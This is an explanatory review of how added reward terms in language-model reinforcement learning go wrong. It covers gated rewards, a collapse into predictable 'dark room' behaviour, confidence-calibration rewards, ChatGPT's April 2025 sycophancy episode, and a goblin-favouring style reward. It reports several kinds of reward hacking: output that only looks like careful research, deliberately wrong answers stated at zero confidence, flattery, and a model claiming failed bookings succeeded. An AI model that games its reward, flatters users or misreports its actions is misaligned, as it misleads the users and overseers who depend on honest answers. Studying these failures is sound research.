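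*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the same problem from a practitioner's perspective. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The main term measured, from 0 to 1, how much the answer's words overlapped with the correct answer's. Another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved texts, and the other three penalized using too many searches, repeating searches and writing malformed commands.

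By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. The model had learned to produce output that looked like careful research. Verma first suspected that long outputs were hitting the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again. Verma concludes that the hack comes from the reward's "structure, not its weights", since any sum of independent rewards leaves the model some way to earn the easy ones.

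Verma's remedy was a gradual gate, which multiplies the four added parts by x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the overlap with the correct answer. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Unlike a strict gate, this still gives a well-supported answer a higher reward than a lucky guess when both are only partly right. But if the model gets almost nothing right, the multiplier stays near 0 and the model learns almost nothing from the added parts, so Verma recommends training on example answers first.

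This gate applies to the penalties as well as the bonus, so a completely wrong answer is not penalised for wasted searches. If the added terms totalled less than about −1.37, a perfect answer would receive a lower reward than a wrong one. A developer who uses this formula therefore has to keep the penalties small, as LACONIC did by capping its length penalty so that long correct answers would still score higher than short wrong ones.

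The evidence for the gate is suggestive. A run without it did worse but did not collapse, while a run rewarded only for correct answers collapsed into constant searching. Of the three tests that each removed one added part, two stopped early and the third had not begun. Two later evaluations of the best model gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma reports this disagreement as unresolved. The gap is larger than the fall in accuracy that first revealed the problem.

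Verma also tried normalising the five parts separately, independently of NVIDIA's version. None of four attempts beat the gated sum. Verma attributes this to correlation between the parts. A model that searches more tends to support its answers better but also incurs more penalties, so the separate advantages partly cancel. That may be right, but one of the four runs crashed and another ran out of memory, so they are weaker evidence than four completed runs would be.

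### A reward whose weight cancelled out

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a more drastic failure from rewarding agents for predicting what they would see next. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks in up to 50 steps. Completing a task earned a reward of 10, and failing earned 0. Agents learn slowly when rewards are this rare, so it seems sensible to reward them for understanding their surroundings as well.

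At each step, the language model predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The added reward was the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by a weight λ of 0.1. These changes telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so the added rewards in an episode sum to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. The shaping theorem doesn't apply, because the score depends on the agent's predictions as well as the state of the game. Still, a reward this small looks harmless.

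With GRPO, the added term caused the agent to fail. The 4-billion-parameter model improved at first, then declined, and completed no tasks from step 85 onward. Its predictions had become perfect, and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. The agent had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Wang compares this to the "dark room" puzzle in philosophy, about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't shut itself in one.

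The cause is the division by the standard deviation. If every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in their prediction rewards. Suppose two failed attempts have prediction scores of 0.2 and 0.6. With λ = 0.1, they earn 0.02 and 0.06, and their advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. With λ = 0.01, they earn 0.002 and 0.006, and their advantages are the same. In symbols, for an attempt with score s:

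(λs − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

The division cancels the weight. The effect was larger in practice than in this example because the software compared up to 200 individual steps from four attempts, which could give a single step a much larger advantage. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in failed groups, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

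An agent that seeks predictable places completes fewer tasks, so more groups consist entirely of failures. In those groups, the prediction reward determines what the agent learns, which pushes it further toward predictable places. Wang trained agents with λ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and all of them collapsed, with final success rates between 0% and 1%. λ doesn't cancel exactly, because agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action. But as long as prediction rewards account for most of the variation in a group, no weight above zero is small enough to be safe.

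Wang then changed one thing at a time. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model over 140 games, with a margin of error of about eight points on each figure except the second:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 0.7% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 57.9% |
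| Prediction reward, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, normalised separately | 27.9% |

Removing the division alone restored baseline performance. The prediction reward had no measurable benefit, since the agent did at least as well without it. Normalising the rewards separately prevented the collapse but left the agent below the baseline, both in this run and in a second one. With separate normalisation, the weight does affect the updates because the program applies it afterwards, but the prediction reward still gets a fixed share of every update, however little its scores vary.

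Wang removed the reward from an agent that had already collapsed by switching off the division, but the agent completed no tasks in any later test because it no longer had any successes to learn from. Reducing λ to zero worked only when Wang did it before the decline began.

The same cancellation can affect a length reward. If a model always or never solves a problem, its answers earn different rewards only because of length, so GRPO's normalisation cancels the length weight. This may partly explain why lowering that weight did so little in the mathematics experiments. PAPO has the same weakness when every answer is wrong. Every correctness advantage is then zero, so PAPO keeps the length advantages in full and the final normalisation cancels α. A gated reward avoids the problem in groups with no correct answers because none of the answers earns it.

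Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't always help. In NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment, it left the model unable to learn the format at all. The division amplifies any small reward, and whether that helps depends on whether the model can earn the reward in a way the developer doesn't want.

### How far the collapse generalises

The study is unusually thorough for one independent researcher. It covers 74 training runs on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Wang published a fingerprint of each prediction before its runs finished so that nobody could alter it afterwards. Some predictions were wrong. For example, Wang expected the largest model to collapse last, but it collapsed at step 65, after the smallest model (step 30) and before the 4-billion-parameter one.

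All the models are from the Qwen3 family, and all the prediction rewards are variations on one design. Most settings had a single run, with about a quarter of the usual amount of training. The algebra holds for any model, but the speed and severity of the collapse might differ between models.

The collapse did recur in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agents with the prediction reward succeeded in at most 1% of episodes, while agents without it succeeded in 60% in a small version of the shop and 29% in a large one. WebShop gives partial credit, but task rewards that vary less than the added ones within a group are enough to cause the collapse, even when not every attempt fails completely. Wang also tried other training algorithms on ALFWorld. Training collapsed with one that divides by a group's standard deviation, but not with three that don't, including PPO.

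A large advantage alone doesn't cause a collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied as much, success during training fell to about 23%, but not to zero. The agent couldn't influence the random numbers, so it couldn't learn to increase them. For a collapse, the added reward also has to keep varying within groups while it dominates the update. Wang says that meeting this criterion signals danger, but failing to meet it doesn't guarantee safety. One reward that met it did little harm.

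By this criterion, a length reward with a fixed limit should be less dangerous than a prediction reward. Once every answer in a group is under the limit, they all receive the same length reward, so it no longer affects the update. This fits NVIDIA's mathematics runs, where the models lost accuracy while learning to be brief and later regained some of it. A reward for being shorter than the other answers in the group would be riskier, because it would keep favouring the shortest answer however short they all became.

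## Language models: a reward for stating confidence accurately

A reward for short answers competes with correctness because a model can earn it with a short wrong answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that provably does not conflict with correctness. In its method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a language model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and loses reward when the confidence is inaccurate. The proof depends on the exact form of the penalty, and under another standard way of scoring confidence, a model can gain reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

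The method addresses a side effect of rewarding only correct answers. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model loses no reward by guessing or by sounding certain. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, a model trained only for correctness named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model was also wrong but gave a confidence of 25%.

### Why honesty and accuracy don't conflict

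Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared gap is the Brier score, published in 1950 to assess probability forecasts. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.2, the rewards are 0.36 and −0.04.

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

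p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

This multiplies out to 2pq − q², which equals

p² − (q − p)²

The second square is zero only when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, the expected reward with honest reporting is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0.

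*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards of this kind are equivalent to a set of bets. For RLCR, there is one bet for every threshold t between 0 and 1. It wins 2(1 − t) if the answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong, so it is worth taking only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t. Stating a confidence of q means taking all the bets with thresholds below q. The RLCR reward is the integral of their payoffs from t = 0 to t = q, which is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

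### A score that rewards deliberate error

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score is another. It adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Since both logarithms are negative, this is also a penalty, and it too is smallest on average at q = p. With a weight of 1, the expected total for an honest report is

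p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0 for an answer known to be wrong and about −0.19 for one that is right half the time. The model can therefore gain by replacing its best guess with nonsense and stating a confidence close to 0. These are the expected totals for honest reports:

| Chance of being right | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
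| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Doubling the weight on the Brier score has the same effect below 50%.

The general condition, given by Damani and colleagues, is that at any given confidence, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for being right. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so any weight up to 1 is safe. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness is always enough. Limiting how low the confidence can go solves this. If q can't fall below 1/203, a weight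 of about 0.19 is safe. A designer can therefore calculate the largest safe weight instead of searching for it by trial and error, as the people who tuned driving penalties had to.

A model rewarded only for stating its confidence accurately can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but 0% accurate. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score, but only to train the model's confidence in an answer it has already given.

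### Whether models learn to do it

Damani and colleagues first tested the logarithmic score on a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never right. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, a model trained with the logarithmic score answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score. Damani and colleagues concluded that many datasets might not lead to this kind of reward hacking in practice.

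Tan and colleagues found it on real questions a year later. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed, and measured its accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier score, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier score, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
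| With logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, where an honest attempt earns the least reward on average. The models answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost nothing. On another mathematics set, doubling the Brier weight made hardly any difference, even on hard problems. The theory shows when deliberate error would be rewarded, but Tan and colleagues leave open when training will produce it.

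### What RLCR gained

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. For two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of possible errors in the answer and then stated its confidence.

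They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so 0 is perfect. Low calibration error isn't enough, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out, because a model that is right 60% of the time can achieve it by always stating 60%. The last column therefore gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half:

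| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% |
| Six other subjects, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Six other subjects, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 47% |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 67% |
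| Five other subjects, correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 52% |
| Five other subjects, RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 60% |

Calibration improved greatly, and accuracy on the training subjects fell by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.09 without the analysis, compared with 0.34 for the model trained only for correctness with the analysis. A separate model trained to judge the first model's answers came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in mathematics. RLCR's practical advantage is that it needs only one model.

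The averages for unfamiliar subjects don't show the large errors in both directions. On CommonsenseQA, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model was right 91% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.30, so it was mostly underconfident. The model trained only for correctness had an error of just 0.09 there, because it was always nearly certain and the questions were easy. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the RLCR model was right only 12% of the time and had an error of 0.34 from overconfidence.

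### Later tests of the accuracy claim

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes RLCR as fixing overconfidence "without giving up any accuracy". Four groups reran the method in 2026 to compare it with their own: Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*; Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*; and Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*. These are their results on the subjects they trained on, with correctness-only training first and RLCR second:

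| Rerun | Model and subject | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% / 56.5% | 0.37 / 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% / 65.3% | 0.32 / 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% / 68.2% | 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 58.1% / 55.3% | 0.18 / 0.08 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% / 66.0% | 0.32 / 0.16 |
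| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% / 54.8% | 0.40 / 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% / 52.1% | 0.35 / 0.29 |

Calibration improved every time, but accuracy usually fell, once by more than seven points. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best policy and training may produce a much worse one.

Ma and colleagues blame a conflict during training. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, an update that makes right answers more common also raises its average confidence, which worsens its calibration. Their results suggest that difficulty matters too. RLCR scored higher than correctness-only training on the three easier mathematics tests but lower on both years of the AIME competition, with 32.8% against 40.0% on the 2024 problems.

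The reward formula may explain this. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. Once a model has learned to state 10% on hard problems, being right earns only 0.2 more than being wrong, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. Lowering the stated confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 10% raises the reward by 0.8. Much of what the model learns from a hard problem may therefore be about what confidence to state rather than how to solve it.

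Ma and colleagues address this by rewarding the answer and the confidence separately, with each reward affecting only its own part of the text, so the model can't increase its confidence reward by changing its answer. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Fan and colleagues also found that the method gave good accuracy in mathematics, but its calibration error was 0.22, slightly worse than with no confidence reward.

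The reruns may also understate how well RLCR works. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation pushes models towards overconfidence, even when the reward is a proper score. Damani and colleagues left the division out, but several of the later papers describe GRPO with it.

### Confidence that hardly varies

Wang and colleagues found that, before training, models state a narrow range of confidence. Three models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, and they were often highly confident in wrong answers. Training can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model produces, so it rarely reinforces low ones. During their RLCR run, calibration error fell, but the model didn't get better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one,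 but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They solve this by first fine-tuning the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. This reduced RLCR's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 in mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy. Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens and take the relative probability of one as the confidence, instead of having the model write a number. They train this probability directly rather than through a reward. A user who wants to accept only answers above some confidence then has 372 possible cut-offs in mathematics, compared with 15 for RLCR.

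Lee and Lee kept the RLCR reward but had the model state a second confidence, in its reasoning. A right answer loses reward if the two confidences differ, and a wrong one loses reward for high confidence in the reasoning. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B and reduced calibration error further. But the reward is no longer a proper score, so it doesn't guarantee that honesty is best. With both new penalties at a weight of 1, a model whose answer is right half the time gets the most reward by stating 40%. This bias may help in practice because these models are usually overconfident.

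### Why the proof doesn't carry over to other behaviour

A model can be completely honest about its confidence at any level of ability, so honesty does not make it worse at the task. Some other reward terms conflict with the task whatever their weight. A length penalty favours a shorter answer even when the problem needs a long one, and a penalty for hard braking applies even when braking hard is the right thing to do.

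The confidence reward also needs an outcome that a program can check. The program can test whether about 70% of the answers a model gives 70% confidence are right. When someone asks a robot to walk softly, there is no comparable fact to test its walk against.

A model trained with a checker learns the probability that the checker will accept its answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the expected answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 40%. A checker that requires an exact match would mark this wrong, and training would favour lower confidence in an answer that many people would accept. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues used only problems with numerical answers, because checking errors could make training unstable. Tan and colleagues'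 theory assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. If a model of human preferences judged the answers instead, the same reward would train the language model to predict approval. Its stated confidence could then match the rate of approval perfectly without showing how likely its answers were to be true.

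## ChatGPT in April 2025: a reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A program can't check most of what a chatbot says, so developers also train chatbots on people's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the company's fullest account of the episode. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honest advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the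 system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. The model replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's 29 April statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

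### How an added term can change the winning answer

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update combined several changes, including the ratings reward, improvements to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

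An invented example shows how this could happen. A user is sure that a business plan will work, but the plan has a serious flaw. An honest answer points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. The primary reward is 0.80 for the honest answer and 0.60 for the flattering one. The ratings reward is 0.3 times the chance of a thumbs-up, which is 30% for the honest answer and 80% for the flattering one. A second change to training happens to add another 0.10 to the flattering answer's reward.

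| Total reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With the ratings reward | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| With the second change | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| With both | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, so a developer who tests the changes separately sees no problem. Together they put the flattering answer ahead, although the primary reward is still 0.20 higher for the honest one. The ratings reward alone could also have put the flattering answer ahead at any weight above 0.4.

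OpenAI has not published the rewards or weights it used. Lambert (2025) suggests in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that this model was too easy to exploit. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up.

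Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found some support for this concern in three collections of human preferences. Overall, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. But when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. In another collection, recruited annotators in five countries favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims by 2.3 points. The collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of people judging answers to their own prompts.

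A primary reward learned from preferences may itself favour agreement with the user. For each of many factual questions, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used public reward models to score 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers got the higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where endorsing answers had the higher average reward, and rarer on the others.

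### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update on fixed sets of questions and in a trial with a small number of users. The results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on a reward based on users' ratings, because the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. The testers' impressions, at least, didn't depend on the ratings.

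Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The newspaper also reports that people in the trial were more likely to return to this version each day, and that OpenAI gave these measurements more weight than the team's impressions.

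### How much of it the ratings explain

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change came from the ratings reward, because the company has published no ablation, which would mean retraining the model with one change removed at a time. OpenAI also changed the system prompt around the same time, and Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the original prompt had unintended effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company concluded more firmly that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked.

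Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the version the company restored was sycophantic too, so the new reward can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement describes users' ratings as a regular part of training, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other form.

Sycophancy can also come from stages of training before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage on three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which increased it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The study covered ordinary preference training, not an added reward for thumbs-up clicks.

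OpenAI suspected that memory made sycophancy worse for some users, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a simple version of memory on 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. When the profile matched the user, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. The users were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in practice.

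### Training a chatbot for hearts

The closest published experiment to the missing ablation comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to an answer. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts changed. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

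| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to a friendly message at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The model learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still writing. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

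This experiment shows that the added reward changed the model's behaviour, because nothing else in the training differed. But Han and colleagues measured tone and farewells, not agreement with mistaken users. Hearts are also rare. The 28% increase raised their rate from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 answers, so reactions to a very small share of answers shaped how the model spoke to everyone.

Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model never scored the answers that were trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer for hearts only when it is also helpful enough. The same gating worked for length rewards, but they didn't test it for hearts.

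*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings in another chatbot service. Users tended to click thumbs-up after a final answer but not after a clarifying question, so a model that predicted their ratings favoured long answers over questions. They also clicked it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted ratings as a direct reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

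### Training on ratings alone

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested training without a primary reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, using only ratings from simulated users as the reward. The conversations had 128,000 different starting points and covered therapy, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

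In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, some users wanted encouragement for drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to give it. Similar problems appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

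The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training. If 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users were similarly vulnerable, that would have been 10 million people, yet a user trial that averaged results across all users could easily miss harm to them.

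Two remedies worked poorly. Safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though they improved scores on standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from training helped more. The trained model stopped lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling.

The main limitation is that language models played all the users, and the researchers designed some of these users to reward harm. Later work has the same limitation. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found that training on simulated users who seek validation can shift how a model judges who is at fault in a personal conflict, but several of the effects varied between training runs. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used similar therapy conversations and found that earlier safety training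 can reduce or increase the harm, depending on how the researchers set up the environment.

### The fixes and their results

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials go well. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. About the reward, it said only that it would revise its use of feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not commit in either statement to dropping the ratings reward.

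The programmer Willison (2025) called the first statement "relatively thin". Lambert thought OpenAI had handled the response very well and rejected the view, common among AI researchers, that the company had made the model flattering on purpose. In Lambert's view, the developers had put too much trust in what they could measure. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

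The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) disclosed that one of the fixes was another added reward, based on scoring the model's answers for sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself, and the card doesn't say whether the tests used a different scoring method from the one used in training.

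Shapira and colleagues worked out how large such a penalty has to be to stop training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. In the business-plan example, with both changes in place, the penalty has to equal the difference between the two rewards, 0.94 − 0.89 = 0.05. Both answers then earn the same reward, so training leaves them as common as before. Making the honest answer more common requires a larger penalty. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, or the model would learn to contradict people who are right. That requires a reliable way to detect when the user is wrong. The researchers didn't train a model with their penalty.

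A language model used as a detector can bring the problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for 20 appealing values, and its instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". Models trained on these instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to do the opposite. The researchers had picked the values because they were likely to have this effect.

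Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns in long conversations. But some users found it cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and one of the company's goals was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI then let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". The effects of a later reward for style spread beyond the setting it was meant for, and ChatGPT began mentioning goblins.

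## ChatGPT's goblins: a style reward that spread beyond its setting

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which gave playful answers full of enthusiasm for science and philosophy. OpenAI trained its models in this style with an added reward, which turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The reward applied only to answers in the Nerdy personality, but the creatures began appearing in other answers too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company found the cause. The goblins did much less harm than the flattery that followed the thumbs-up reward a year earlier, and they were much easier to count, so OpenAI could track their spread from one setting to another.

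### How OpenAI found the cause

The investigation began in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find these numbers especially alarming at the time.

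A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The personality's system prompt explained part of this, because it told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy" and to deflate pretension with playful language. People who choose such a personality may also talk more about fantasy games. But OpenAI reasoned that if the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the goblins would have been spread more evenly.

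The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task containing neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

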